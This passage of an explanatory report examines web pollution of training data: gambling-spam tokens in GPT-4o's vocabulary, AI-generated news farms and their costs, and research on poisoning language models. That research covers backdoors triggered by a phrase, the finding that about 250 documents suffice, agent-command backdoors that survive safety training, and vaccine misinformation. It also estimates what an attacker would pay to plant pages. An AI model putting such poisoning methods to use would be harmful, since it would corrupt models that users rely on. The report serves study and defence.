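| GPT-4-turbo | 86.1% | 72.2% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-4o | 88.0% | 43.7% | 96.0% | 54.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90.2% | 46.2% | 96.7% | 51.7% |
| o4-mini | 91.4% | 39.7% | 92.6% | 36.8% |

GPT-4-turbo uses the older vocabulary, so it splits each of these phrases into several smaller tokens that it learned from other text. It repeated all of the phrases correctly. It still did worse at explaining the polluted phrases than the ordinary ones, by about 14 points, probably because betting slang is obscure. GPT-4o's gap was 44 points, so about 30 points may come from the tokens themselves, although the two models differ in other ways.

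A model can fail to repeat a phrase even when the phrase is common enough to have its own token. Zhang and colleagues think this happens because the phrases occurred often in the pretraining corpus but hardly at all in fine-tuning. In their view, the model learned that these phrases appear near one another, so it tends to answer one polluted token with others, but it never learned to use them in conversation.

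OpenAI may instead have built the vocabulary from unfiltered text, then removed much of the spam before training the model. Each phrase would then have a token but would rarely appear in the training text. Earlier research found such tokens in other models.

The first explanation implies that huge numbers of spam pages got through a leading developer's filters, while the second implies that the filters worked and the vocabulary is only a record of what they removed. The models' habit of answering one gambling phrase with another supports the first explanation, since a model can't learn such associations from text it never saw. But the models could have learned them from a fairly small amount of spam that the filters missed, and only OpenAI knows how much that was.

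The researchers found one way such text passes filters. A page from a Chinese news site, which Common Crawl fetched in October 2019, has gambling phrases packed above and below an ordinary article. The name of one lottery game appears 67 times. The page is in mC4, Google's multilingual version of C4. Not all languages end sentences with the same punctuation, so mC4 replaced C4's punctuation rule with a requirement that a page have at least three long lines of text. The article met that requirement, so the filter kept the page, including the gambling phrases.

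### From a token's rank to a share of the text

Byte-pair encoding joins the most frequent pairs first, so a token's number in the vocabulary is roughly its rank by frequency. Zhang and colleagues used this to estimate how much polluted text a vocabulary's source contained, in four steps:

1. They built vocabularies from open corpora and counted how often each token occurred.
2. They fitted curves of the form F(i) = a × i^b to the results, where i is the token's rank, F its frequency, and b a negative number. One curve ran through the middle of the data, and two others marked its upper and lower edges.
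3. For each polluted token, they took the frequency on the middle curve and multiplied it by S, the token's length in bytes.
4. They added these up and divided by the same sum for all Chinese tokens:

polluted share = Σ F(i) × S(i) over polluted tokens / Σ F(i) × S(i) over all Chinese tokens

To check whether a curve fitted to one corpus works for another, the researchers mixed some Chinese pages, including polluted ones, into four open corpora and compared the estimates with the real counts. In most cases, more than 99% of the polluted tokens fell between the upper and lower curves. For Dolma, an earlier relative of Dolma 3, only 60% to 69% did when the curves came from another corpus. The researchers had set those curves far enough apart to include nearly all of the original data, which partly explains the high percentages. A token between them could still be many times more or less common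 than the middle curve predicts.

The method's estimate of total pollution is more reliable than its estimate for any one token, because some of the errors cancel out. It estimated that 3.13% of the Chinese text in mC4 was polluted. A manual check of the corpus's tokens found 2.14%, so the estimate was too high by nearly half. The breakdown by category was less accurate than the total. By either figure, gambling, pornography and similar material made up 2% to 3% of the Chinese text in mC4, a public, filtered corpus that developers have used to train models.

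The estimate for GPT-4o is much less certain. Zhang and colleagues chose a single token, the name of a Japanese adult-film actress, because three shorter fragments of the name are also tokens and appear to have no other use. From the token's rank of 185,946, they calculated that the name made up 0.000085% of the Chinese text. They divided this by the name's share of the text on pages that mention it and concluded that such pages made up about 0.5% of GPT-4o's Chinese training text.

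That last step multiplies the first figure, and any error in it, by almost 6,000. It also assumes that the pages in OpenAI's data mention the name as often as the pages the researchers found in Common Crawl. As a check, the researchers mixed the Common Crawl pages into an open corpus at 0.5% and built a new vocabulary. The name ranked 181,497th, close to its rank in GPT-4o, while larger and smaller shares gave clearly different ranks. This confirms that the arithmetic is consistent, but it can't show whether OpenAI's data resembled those pages, because the estimate was based on the same pages. The researchers acknowledge that they can't verify the figure.

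They report that the name appears about 2.6 times as often in GPT-4o's training data as the polite Chinese word for "hello", but this is probably wrong. The two tokens have nearly the same rank, 185,946 and 188,633 respectively, so the curve gives them nearly the same frequency. The formula then multiplies frequency by length, and the name has five characters while the greeting has two, a ratio of 2.5. The name therefore seems to take up about 2.6 times as much of the text while occurring about as often. It is still surprising that the name would be about as common as a greeting, though people may more often write shorter, more casual greetings.

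The hand-checked figure for mC4 is the better guide to the size of the problem. If Chinese made up a hypothetical 5% of a corpus and 2.14% of that Chinese text was polluted, the polluted text would be about 0.1% of the whole corpus, the share researchers mostly used in the poisoning experiments of 2024. Spammers who had no interest in language models may have reached that share by accident. But they were promoting rival sites, so no single claim came close to 0.1%. Researchers tested whether models could explain or repeat the spam phrases, not whether the models had become more likely to recommend a casino.

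## AI-generated news sites and the fall in the cost of a page, 2023–2026

The gambling sites that polluted GPT-4o's vocabulary repeated the same phrases across thousands of pages, partly because varied, readable text still cost money. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. It could write a passable news article in seconds, and publishers soon began filling whole sites with its output.

In April 2023 analysts at NewsGuard found 49 news sites, in seven languages, that seemed to consist mostly or entirely of AI-generated text. According to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, the analysts searched for phrases that chatbots commonly produce, then used text classification to check the sites. This method mainly finds publishers careless enough to leave those phrases in.

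### NewsGuard's count

NewsGuard has updated its total ever since.

| Date | Sites |
|---|---|
| May 2023 | 49 |
| Later in 2023, when its public tracker opened | 150 |
| December 2023 | 614 |
| March 2026 | 3,006 |
| June 2026 | 3,749 |

The tracker's opening figure comes from MediaPost's *NewsGuard To Track AI-Generated Misinformation*. The figures for December 2023 and June 2026 come from *La mentira ya trabaja a tres turnos* (2026), a column in the Spanish newspaper La Región. The column calculates that the total grew more than 76-fold in three years, though some of that growth reflects a wider definition and better search tools. In 2023 NewsGuard counted sites that were mostly or entirely machine-written, but by 2026 it counted any site with a substantial portion of machine-written content.

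Since March 2026, NewsGuard has used AI-detection software from Pangram Labs to find sites with a large share of AI-generated text. NewsGuard's analysts then remove false positives and check the remaining sites against its other criteria, which cover disclosure and presentation.

NewsGuard said in March that its count of AI-generated news sites had more than doubled in a year and was growing by 300 to 500 a month. The count then rose from 3,006 to 3,749 by June, or roughly 250 a month. The new detector may at first have found a backlog of older sites, or NewsGuard may have removed some that had closed, so the monthly rate is a poor guide to how many sites people are starting.

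According to The Decoder's *AI spam websites flood the web with false information*, NewsGuard has said the real number of such sites is likely much higher because detection is imperfect.

### How often detectors are wrong

The first detectors of AI-written text were inaccurate. OpenAI released one in January 2023 that, in the company's own tests, caught 26% of AI-written text and wrongly flagged 9% of human text. It withdrew the detector six months later. *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (Liang et al., 2023) tested seven detectors on 91 essays that non-native speakers had written for an English test. On average, the detectors labelled 61% of the essays as AI-generated.

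Newer detectors do better, though their accuracy still depends on the kind of text. Judging a whole site is also easier than judging a single page. Suppose an analyst samples 20 articles from a site and calls it machine-written if the detector flags at least 10. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* found a false-positive rate of 4.5% on English pages. At that rate, if errors were independent, a site written by people would fail this test about four times in a billion. At the 28.5% rate the paper found on mixed-language pages, it would fail about 3.4% of the time. The errors aren't independent, though, because articles on one site share writers, subjects and templates, which is a good reason to have people review the results.

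The software misses more AI-generated text in languages other than English. The same study found a 36% detection rate for those languages, so the software would flag about seven of the 20 articles on a fully automated site, and the site would usually pass.

Detectors also can't determine whether a text is true or why somebody published it. A corpus developer who dropped every flagged page would lose honest articles polished with a chatbot and keep any false claims written by hand.

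### Manach's 15,000 French sites

Jean-Marc Manach, a journalist at the French news site Next, does not use detectors, because he thinks they make too many errors in both directions. At the beginning of 2024 his Google Alerts started sending him to news sites he had never heard of, and he found that their journalists did not exist. Jordaan (2026), in *He’s found 15 000+ fake AI news sites*, describes how his list grew:

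| Date | French-language sites |
|---|---|
| May 2024 | About 75 |
| September 2024 | More than 250 |
| December 2024 | More than 500 |
| February 2025 | 1,000 |
| July 2026 | 15,000 |

He had also found about 1,500 sites in English, more than 200 in German and 130 in Spanish. At the time, NewsGuard's total for 16 languages was a quarter the size of his French list.

Most of this gap probably comes from how the two find sites. NewsGuard has to establish that a particular site meets its criteria. Manach looks for the owner by checking who registered the domain, what else that person owns, and which other sites use the same advertising ID, the code an advertising company uses to identify whom to pay. A single suspicious site can therefore lead him to hundreds more.

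Manach also works mainly in French. French is unlikely to have ten times as many of these sites as English, so his English figure is low mostly because he has searched less in English. His list may also include sites that NewsGuard would leave out. Some of the owners run link farms, and a site that exists only to carry links may not look much like a news site.

Comparing the two lists would give a better estimate of the total, by a method biologists use to count animals. If one list has A sites, the other has B, and M sites appear on both, the total is roughly A × B/M. For example, if NewsGuard had 400 French sites and 300 of them were also among the 15,000 on Manach's list, the estimate would be 15,000 × 400/300, or 20,000. That would probably be too low, because both searches are more likely to find conspicuous sites.

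Manach found that fewer than 300 publishers, mostly one-person or very small businesses, launched more than 75% of the sites, an average of at least 37 each. About 100 of these publishers run link farms of more than 20 news sites, and a few run more than 100 or even more than 10,000. It is unclear how many of the largest farms' sites are on his list, since a farm of 10,000 would make up two-thirds of it.

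This concentration makes the sites easier to act against, because an advertising company could stop payments to most of them by cutting off 300 accounts. It could also make the pollution more consistent than that of rival spammers, since one person with several hundred news sites could publish the same claim on all of them in an afternoon. Most of these owners want advertising income and have no particular claim to push, but they could publish one for a paying customer.

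### Criticism of NewsGuard

NewsGuard sells its list to advertisers, who can license it or use it through buying platforms such as The Trade Desk to keep their ads off the sites. NewsGuard, like Pangram, therefore benefits if the problem looks large and fast-growing. Manach has no ratings to sell and found far more sites, so the commercial motive doesn't seem to have inflated the total.

The other criticism of NewsGuard is political. In *A Media Watchdog Is Helping To Program AI Models*, an article for the conservative Washington Free Beacon, Sibarium (2026) objects that NewsGuard has offered its credibility ratings to AI companies since February 2023. NewsGuard rates the Chinese state newspaper China Daily more than twice as reliable as the conservative channel Newsmax. Sibarium also recalls that NewsGuard's co-founder Steven Brill suggested in 2020 that the New York Post's story about Hunter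 Biden's laptop was a hoax.

NewsGuard calls its data transparent and apolitical, and says it scores every outlet against the same published criteria. Uniform criteria can still produce lopsided results, depending on their weights and how analysts apply them.

This criticism matters for a developer filtering a corpus by the credibility ratings. It matters much less for the count of AI content farms, which depends on whether AI wrote the articles and whether the site discloses it. Politics could still affect where the analysts look. In March 2026, 358 of the 3,006 sites belonged to Storm-1516, a pro-Russian influence operation, and a company that watches for such operations will find more of their sites.

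### What a machine-written page costs

AI companies charge by the token, and a news article of about 750 words takes roughly 1,000 tokens. The cost of writing one is:

cost = tokens × price per million tokens/1,000,000

The table applies this to four OpenAI models at their list prices when they came out.

| Model | Price per million output tokens | One article | One million articles |
|---|---|---|---|
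| GPT-4 (March 2023) | $60 | 6 cents | $60,000 |
| GPT-4o mini (July 2024) | $0.60 | 0.06 cents | $600 |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | $10 | 1 cent | $10,000 |
| GPT-5 nano (August 2025) | $0.40 | 0.04 cents | $400 |

These figures leave out the instructions and any source article the model has to read, which cost much less per token. They also leave out the reasoning some models do before they answer, which OpenAI bills as output and could double the cost or more. A million articles at Demand Media's $15 each would have cost $15 million.

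The publisher also needs domains and servers to host the articles. The counterfeiters of 2014 paid about $10 for a domain, and the operators whom Moore and colleagues studied in 2011 paid about $140 a month for a server. Suppose somebody spreads a million articles over 1,000 new domains and hosts them on ten servers for three months.

1. The domains cost 1,000 × $10, or $10,000.
2. The servers cost 10 × $140 × 3, or $4,200.
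3. The writing costs between $400 and $10,000, depending on the model.

The total is between $14,600 and $24,200, or about two cents a page. With the cheapest model, writing makes up less than 3% of the total, so even free AI models would make little difference to this publisher. Putting more articles on each domain would save more.

Jack Brewster, an editor at NewsGuard, described setting up an automated local news site in a 2024 Wall Street Journal article, *How I Built an AI-Powered, Self-Running Propaganda Machine for $105*. He had no technical expertise and hired a freelance developer. Two days later, he had a site that could publish thousands of articles a day, nearly all of them rewritten from real news outlets without credit, and slanted towards the political side he chose. If such a site published 1,000 articles a day for a month, the set-up cost would be about a third of a cent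 per article.

At two cents a page, the 56,000 planted pages in the invented example would cost about $1,100 instead of $5,600. Zhang and colleagues mostly used a much larger dose of two million surviving pages, and the cost of reaching it depends almost entirely on the survival rate. If half the pages survived, a poisoner would have to publish four million, for about $80,000. If 1.8% survived, the poisoner would have to publish 111 million, for about $2.2 million. Now that pages are cheap to write, the main difficulty is getting them crawled and past the filters.

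### What a page earns

In 2010 an eHow article needed about 1,115 views to earn back its writer's fee. A page that costs two cents would need two views at the same advertising rate, and 15 views at a tenth of that rate. Demand Media had to predict which articles would draw readers, but a publisher with these costs can publish everything and use the revenue from a few successful pages to cover the rest.

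One French site copied about 6,000 articles a day until more than 40 news organisations took legal action against it. Demand Media had needed more than 10,000 contributors to produce about as many a day. Manach also saw 500 articles published in one day under a single journalist's name. Many were versions of the same story, published to improve the chance that Google or Microsoft's MSN portal would recommend one.

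The main target is Google Discover, a feed of recommended articles that appears on people's phones without a search. Almost 20% of the 1,000 news sites that Discover recommended most in summer 2025 were AI-generated, by Manach's count. The audience company Médiamétrie found in December 2025 that the 250 most recommended of these sites reached 15 to 16 million people a month in France, three-quarters of them aged 50 or over. By April 2026 the figure was 23 million, about a third of the population. It includes anyone who opened a page in the month, so it is weak evidence of how much people read or believed.

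Some owners make hundreds or thousands of dollars a day. Two earned more than $2 million in three months from one English-language site on Google Discover. According to Manach, people stayed on its misleading articles to examine them and write complaints, and Google's software counted the extra time as a sign of interest.

These sites earn most of their money from programmatic advertising, which software places automatically. In October 2025 a site called News 24 falsely claimed that Coca-Cola had threatened to withdraw its Super Bowl sponsorship over the half-time performer. Coca-Cola does not sponsor the Super Bowl. Advertisements for Expedia, AT&T and several other large companies appeared next to the story. NewsGuard had earlier found advertisements for 141 well-known brands on such sites within two months.

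A false story can also spread well beyond the site that first published it. WPSU's *The Ultimate Noise* (2026) describes a November 2023 article on the website Global Village Space claiming that a celebrated Israeli psychiatrist had killed himself and left a note implicating the prime minister. NewsGuard found that AI had written the article, and the psychiatrist appears to have been fictitious. An Iranian television show featured the claim, and media sites repeated it in Arabic, English and Indonesian. Each repetition put the claim on another page in different words, which a crawler could collect and deduplication would not recognise as a copy.

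### Buying an established title: Brown Brothers Media

A new domain has no links or reputation, and few readers will find it without a recommendation from Google. The quickest way around this is to buy a site that people already know. Many small publishers have good reason to sell. Axios' *The digital world disruption* (2026) reports that small publishers lost 60% of their visits from search over two years, compared with 22% for large publishers, as Google answered more questions itself.

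*How Three Brothers Built an AI Slop Empire* (Harrison Dupré and Christian, 2026) reports that Brown Brothers Media, run by the brothers Justin, Lachlan and Brendan Brown, bought online publications with an established subject, such as space travel or parenting, and then published many thousands of AI-generated articles a month on them. In 2025 the company said its sites drew more than 50 million page views a month.

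*Trei frați au construit un imperiu media bazat pe AI* (2026), Ziua News' Romanian translation of the investigation, cites an estimate by the analytics firm Similarweb that the network averaged 64.7 million visits a month over the previous year. That would put it slightly ahead of CBS News and Forbes. The network had about a dozen staff.

The reporters found more than 50 invented writers on Brown Brothers Media's sites. Space Daily published articles by a Dr James Whitfield, supposedly a researcher at the European Space Agency, but the agency said it had no record of him. VegOut, a vegan food site, ran an "investigation" in which a fictitious writer tracked his recycling with Apple AirTags. The article closely matched a 2024 report by a San Diego television station that had done the same thing. The company acknowledged that many articles from before May 2026 carried bylines that did not belong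 to real people, according to Mancini's *Google Warns Publishers That Fake Writers...*.

For a training corpus, a purchase like this matters more than thousands of new domains, because a news title that changes owner keeps the links that Common Crawl favours. Anyone who checked the domain by hand might also recognise the name and trust it. A cheaper technique is to register a lapsed domain that a published dataset still points to.

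### Google's rules since 2024

In March 2024 Google announced three new spam policies in Google's *What web creators should know about our March 2024 core update* (2024).

- Scaled content abuse, or mass-publishing pages to manipulate rankings, replaced a rule against "spammy auto-generated content", as Search Engine Journal points out. Under the new wording it no longer matters whether a person or a program wrote the pages.
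- Expired domain abuse means buying a lapsed domain and filling it with content of little value, so that it ranks on the strength of its old reputation.
- Site reputation abuse means placing other companies' pages on a trusted site to borrow its ranking, such as coupon pages on a newspaper's website.

Google began enforcing the first two that month and gave site owners until May to comply with the third, according to Search Engine Roundtable (2024).

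Brown Brothers Media doesn't fit neatly into these categories. It bought publications that were still operating, so their domains had not expired, and it owned both the sites and the articles, so no outside company was using the sites' reputation. The remaining category is scaled content abuse, but a company with tens of millions of visits a month can argue that readers value its pages.

Google has since weakened its rule on borrowed reputation in Europe. Publishers complained that the rule penalised them for hosting content from commercial partners, and the European Commission opened an investigation under the Digital Markets Act, which allows fines of up to 10% of worldwide turnover. From 30 August 2026, Google stopped applying the rule's manual penalties to results shown in the European Economic Area (Mint, *Google changes Europe spam policy*). It replaced them with a system that can rank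 the affected part of a site separately from the rest, according to Montti (2026), in *Google Updates Site Reputation Abuse Policy*. The penalties still apply elsewhere.

Google already instructed the people who rate its search results to give the lowest rating to AI content with made-up author profiles. After the investigation of Brown Brothers Media, it added to its public guidance that fabricated profiles are deceptive and a sign of a low-quality page, but it announced no change to its rankings.

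### Whether the results improved

Google expected the March 2024 changes, together with its earlier work, to reduce low-quality, unoriginal content in search results by 40%. When it finished the rollout in April, it reported a 45% reduction. It did not publish the data behind either figure. Search Engine Roundtable's *~80% Feel Google's March Core & Spam Updates Won't Reduce Low-Quality Search Results* (2024) reports that about 80% of voters in a poll on X, which received 1,385 votes, predicted that Google would miss its target. The voters were followers of a writer on the search industry, and the poll measures only how little they trusted Google.

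Outside evidence suggests that the sites kept reaching people. Manach's estimate for Discover dates from more than a year after the new rules, and his audience figures rose by about half between December 2025 and April 2026. But Discover is separate from search, and he has no comparable figure from before March 2024. A fair test would compare the same searches before and after the change, as Moore and colleagues did with Panda. AI writing also became much cheaper over the same period, so search results could have got worse even if the rules worked.

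The case of Brown Brothers Media is stronger evidence that enforcement was weak. Two and a half years after the rules took effect, its sites often filled the top of Google News's "For You" page with slightly different versions of one story. Google gave reporters investigating the company a generic comment and appeared to take no lasting action until they published their investigation on 17 September 2026. *That Company That Buys Struggling News Sites* (Harrison Dupré and Christian, 2026) reports that the sites then showed signs of heavy suppression in Search and Google News, and that the company had stopped publishing by the end of the month.

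Bad publicity may not have been the only cause. Southern (2026), in *Google Completes September 2026 Spam Update After Nearly 14 Days*, reported on 8 October that Google had finished its slowest spam update of the year, which must have begun around 24 September. The update could have caught the sites without any special action by Google. By then, the network had been one of the most visited in English for at least a year.

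Brown Brothers Media had deleted large amounts of its content when the reporters began asking questions, but any articles that Common Crawl had already fetched remain in its archive under the names of the magazines the company bought.

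## How much poisoned text changes a model: experiments from 2023 to 2025

A planted page now costs about two cents, so the price of poisoning a model depends mainly on how many planted pages the corpus must contain. Until 2025 researchers usually expressed that number as a share of the training data, which implied that larger corpora would be harder to poison. But in a large set of training runs from October 2025, the success of one kind of attack depended on the number of poisoned documents, and the size of the corpus made almost no difference.

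### Sixty dollars of expired domains

Most research on poisoning assumed that an attacker could alter the training data. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) investigated whether an outsider could do so. They examined ten large datasets, mostly of captioned images, whose publishers distribute only a list of links. Republishing the images would raise problems of cost, privacy and copyright, so each user downloads them from the original websites, sometimes years after the list came out. By then some of the domains have lapsed, and anyone who buys one controls what later users download from it.

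Spammers buy expired domains for their old links, but an attacker could buy them to control images that a dataset still points to. At July 2023 prices, controlling 0.01% of the images in either LAION-400M or COYO-700M would have cost about $60 a year. That is roughly 41,000 images in the first and 75,000 in the second. Older datasets were more exposed. Expired domains hosted 6.5% of the images in a 2010 collection of celebrity faces, compared with 0.7% in LAION-400M, from 2021.

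To find out whether anyone still used the old lists, the researchers bought some of the lapsed domains and logged the requests without serving any images. They counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. They also looked for signs that such an attack had already happened and found none.

The researchers replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the total, in their own copy of LAION-400M and trained an image-recognition model on it. In 60% of cases, the model mislabelled the picture they had targeted.

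The $60 figure doesn't apply to text from Common Crawl, because Common Crawl stores the pages themselves and not just links to them. Buying a lapsed domain today changes only what later crawls collect from it.

Datasets that store text can be poisoned when the text is copied. Many corpora take Wikipedia from its regular snapshots, and a malicious edit that is live when the snapshot reaches the article stays in that copy even if editors revert it minutes later. Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could have altered 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles this way. They made no edits to test the estimate, and acknowledged that bans and limits on editing would probably keep the real figure lower.

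### Four attacks at one dose

In 2024 Zhang and colleagues tested how poisoned training text affects language models. They trained models of five sizes from scratch, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters (weights), on 100 billion tokens each. In the main experiments, poison made up 0.1% of the text, or 100 million tokens. They then fine-tuned every model on clean data.

| What the attacker wanted | Trigger phrase needed | Result after fine-tuning |
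|---|---|---|
| Gibberish in place of an answer | Yes | Up to 100% of answers were gibberish when the trigger was present |
| Disclosure of the text the model had been given | Yes | Models with more than 1 billion parameters leaked more than clean models did under a hand-written attack |
| Compliance with harmful requests | Yes | No consistent rise in unsafe answers |
| A preference for one product, or a false fact | No | Models favoured the planted answer more often than clean models did |

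The third attack often made models incoherent when a prompt contained the trigger. Zhang and colleagues suggest that their models were too weak to learn something as complex as answering a harmful request coherently, so a more capable model might still be vulnerable.

Ordinary testing would probably have missed the gibberish backdoor. Without the trigger, the poisoned models' output was indistinguishable from that of clean ones.

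The team tested smaller shares of poisoned text only for the gibberish attack. A share of 0.01% worked about as well as 0.1%, and the backdoor still clearly survived fine-tuning at 0.001%. The researchers did not consider the next share down, 0.0001%, clearly effective.

Because every model was trained on the same 100 billion tokens, a share of 0.001% always meant one million tokens. The experiment therefore couldn't show whether the share or the amount of poisoned text mattered.

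The belief test used 50 pairs of products and 50 factual comparisons, such as which of two rivers is longer. For each pair, the researchers asked questions they had kept out of the training data and checked whether the model gave the planted answer a higher probability than the alternative. This can detect a slight preference that might rarely change what a user reads.

The team seems to have trained one belief-poisoned model of each size on all 100 comparisons together, judging by the number of models it planned to release. If it divided the poison evenly, each comparison received about one million tokens, or 0.001% of the corpus. That is a hundredth of the total dose, but still equal to about 2,000 pages of 500 tokens repeating the same preference.

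### 250 documents, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, separated the effect of the share of poisoned text from the effect of its amount. The team, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They gave each model about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently, so the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

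The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each corpus. They also trained the two smaller models on half and on double the usual amount of text. They trained three models for each of the 24 resulting combinations, for a total of 72.

The poison was meant to make a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase and write normally otherwise. The researchers measured the effect by how much perplexity rose when they added the trigger to a prompt. A rise of 50 meant visibly damaged text. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 the rise exceeded 200 at every model size by the end of training.

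The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contain 420,000 tokens. The table shows what share of corpora of different sizes that is, and how many documents of the same length a 0.1% dose would require. The last row is hypothetical.

| Corpus | 250 documents as a share of tokens | Documents needed for a 0.1% share |
|---|---|---|
| 6 billion tokens (the smallest, for a 600-million-parameter model) | 0.007% | About 3,600 |
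| 12 billion tokens (the usual amount for that model) | 0.0035% | About 7,100 |
| 260 billion tokens (for the 13-billion-parameter model) | 0.00016% | About 155,000 |
| 10 trillion tokens | 0.0000042% | About 6 million |

The attack worked about equally well on the smallest and largest corpora, although the poisoned share was 43 times smaller in the largest. This fits the earlier results of Zhang and colleagues, whose gibberish attack worked with one million poisoned tokens and was doubtful with 100,000. The threshold that Souly and colleagues found, between 168,000 and 420,000 tokens, falls within that range. The comparison is rough because the two teams used different documents and only Zhang and colleagues measured the effect after fine-tuning.

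Souly and colleagues had expected two effects to oppose each other: a larger corpus dilutes the poison, but a larger model learns from fewer examples. The runs with half and double the usual text suggest that these effects don't fully explain the results, since the attack worked about equally well when the clean text quadrupled and the model's size stayed the same. If the trigger hardly ever appears in clean text, that text may do little to weaken the link between the trigger and its effect.

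The team repeated the test with a different behaviour, in which the trigger made a model switch from English to German. They resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, from its published halfway point. The number of poisoned samples again predicted the attack's success much better than their share of the training data did.

The model did need more poisoned samples when the researchers packed more of them into each batch, the group of texts a model processes before it adjusts its weights. When every sample in a batch was poisoned, a strong effect took four batches of 1,024 samples each. The figure of 250 documents therefore applies to one behaviour, with the documents scattered thinly. Scattered documents are the more realistic case, since developers normally shuffle a corpus before training.

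Fine-tuning gave a similar result with even smaller numbers. When the team fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo on 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples, the language-switching backdoor passed an 80% success rate at between 50 and 90 poisoned examples in all three cases. They fitted this formula, where β is the number of poisoned examples and n the size of the dataset:

success rate = (2/n)^(0.9^β)

Solving the formula for β shows that increasing the data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples requires only about five more poisoned examples. Souly and colleagues warn that many other formulas would fit the same data. Fine-tuning data is also much harder for a web publisher to reach.

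### What the 250-document result leaves open

In the main experiment, Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoor would survive the training that turns a raw model into a chatbot. Their smaller tests suggest that it might not. Further pretraining on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor. When they fine-tuned a poisoned Pythia model to answer German questions in English, the backdoor's success rate fell to nearly zero. In GPT-3.5-turbo, 100 examples of this kind brought it below 30%. This training directly opposed the planted behaviour, though, and a developer could do that only for behaviours it already wanted to prevent, such as complying with harmful requests. Answering in gibberish after an unknown phrase usually isn't one of them.

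The researchers also said that more complex behaviour might need more poison. Their largest model, with 13 billion parameters, was small by commercial standards, so the results don't show exactly what would happen in a model many times larger. But the flat trend up to that size gives no reason to expect dilution to start helping.

The attack may also be easier to filter than most. Zhang and colleagues point out that filters based on perplexity might remove documents full of gibberish but would probably let through false claims in ordinary English. At the invented example's survival rate of 1.8%, an attacker would need about 13,900 pages, costing about $280, to get 250 documents into a corpus. Gibberish pages would survive at a lower rate if the developer used a perplexity filter.

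In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied persistence and complexity, the two questions Souly and colleagues left open. They wanted a trigger to make an AI agent, a model that operates a computer for its user, issue a command chosen by the attacker. They pretrained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, with 0.1% of the text poisoned, then trained them on clean data in three further stages.

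The backdoor survived in all three models. Each model had 32 attempts at every test prompt, and a prompt counted as a success if at least one attempt produced the command. With a trigger that could come up in normal work, the attack succeeded on 92.7% of prompts for the 4-billion-parameter model, 51.9% for the middle one and 13.1% for the smallest. With a rare trigger, the figures were 10.5%, 4.0% and 2.1%. If every prompt were equally likely to succeed, 10.5% over 32 attempts would mean only about 0.35% per attempt, but a widely used agent makes many attempts. Clean models never produced the command, and poisoned models almost never did without the trigger.

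Hu and colleagues used a dose of 100 million tokens, almost 240 times the 420,000 tokens in the 250 documents that were enough to make models produce gibberish in Souly and colleagues' experiments. At the lowest dose, 500,000 tokens or 0.0005% of the corpus, the largest model still sometimes produced the command. That dose is close to Souly and colleagues' 420,000 tokens, but Hu and colleagues trained only one model for each of the lower doses. Their results are strong evidence that a pretraining backdoor can outlast safety training. Because they kept the corpus at 100 billion tokens, the results don't show whether the number of documents a backdoor needs stays constant as a corpus grows.

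### Vaccine misinformation

In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (*Nature Medicine*, 2025), neurosurgeon Eric Oermann's team at NYU Langone, a hospital system in New York, tested the effect of putting false medical articles into the training data, with no trigger. This is closer to what propagandists do than planting a backdoor is.

According to Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*, researchers used AI to generate 150,000 articles of medical misinformation within 24 hours and inserted some of them into The Pile, EleutherAI's public training corpus. Replacing one million of 100 billion tokens with about 2,000 articles of vaccine misinformation led to a 4.8% increase in harmful content. If that increase is relative, a model that would have given 100 harmful answers gave about 105.

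The dose was 0.001%, also the smallest at which Zhang and colleagues' gibberish attack clearly survived. A backdoor at that dose reliably takes over the model's answer, while the misinformation slightly raised the rate of harmful answers. The rise still matters in medicine because the harmful answers can reach any patient who asks about the subject. The researchers also proposed checking a model's answers against a knowledge graph, a database of verified relationships between, for example, drugs and diseases. That could catch a false claim whether it came from planted text or from the model's own mistake.

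The dose was a share of one corpus, as in the work of Zhang and colleagues, so the study does not show whether 2,000 articles would have the same effect in a corpus ten times larger.

### The dose depends on the goal

The phrase "250 documents can poison a model of any size" therefore covers only the first of three goals that an attacker might have.

| Goal | Smallest dose with a clear effect | Does the number stay constant as the corpus grows? |
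|---|---|---|
| A hidden behaviour after a trigger | 250 documents, or 420,000 tokens, before safety training; about one million tokens after it | Yes, for gibberish, from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens |
| A changed belief on a subject with little coverage | No study here isolates it | Not tested |
| A changed belief on a subject with a lot of coverage | About one million tokens for a small rise in harmful vaccine content | Not tested |

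Zhang and colleagues' 100 comparisons probably included both widely covered subjects, such as the length of the Nile, and less covered ones, such as the merits of one printer over another. But the researchers grouped the pairs into products and facts, not by how much the corpus already contained about each. They found a consistent lean in both groups, which shows that honest text does not give complete protection against about one million poisoned tokens per claim.

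### Planted claims compete with honest ones

The main objection to extending the 250-document result to beliefs is that planted claims have competition. Suppose, as a crude approximation, that a model repeats a claim in proportion to how often its training text makes it. With P planted pages and H honest pages that contradict them, the chance that the model gives the planted answer is:

P/(P + H)

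A model might repeat a planted claim with a probability equal to the planted pages' share of all pages on the subject. If 40 honest pages compare an obscure printer with its rival, 250 planted pages would make that probability 250/290, or 86%. If 100,000 honest pages cover a famous comparison, the same 250 pages would make it about 0.25%, and the attacker would need 100,000 pages to reach even odds. If the corpus then grew tenfold, and the honest pages with it, the attacker would need a million. The share of planted pages would therefore matter, because their number would have to grow with the corpus.

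For a trigger that appears nowhere else, H is zero no matter how large the corpus becomes. The only remaining question is how many repetitions a model needs to learn the pattern, which Souly and colleagues measured.

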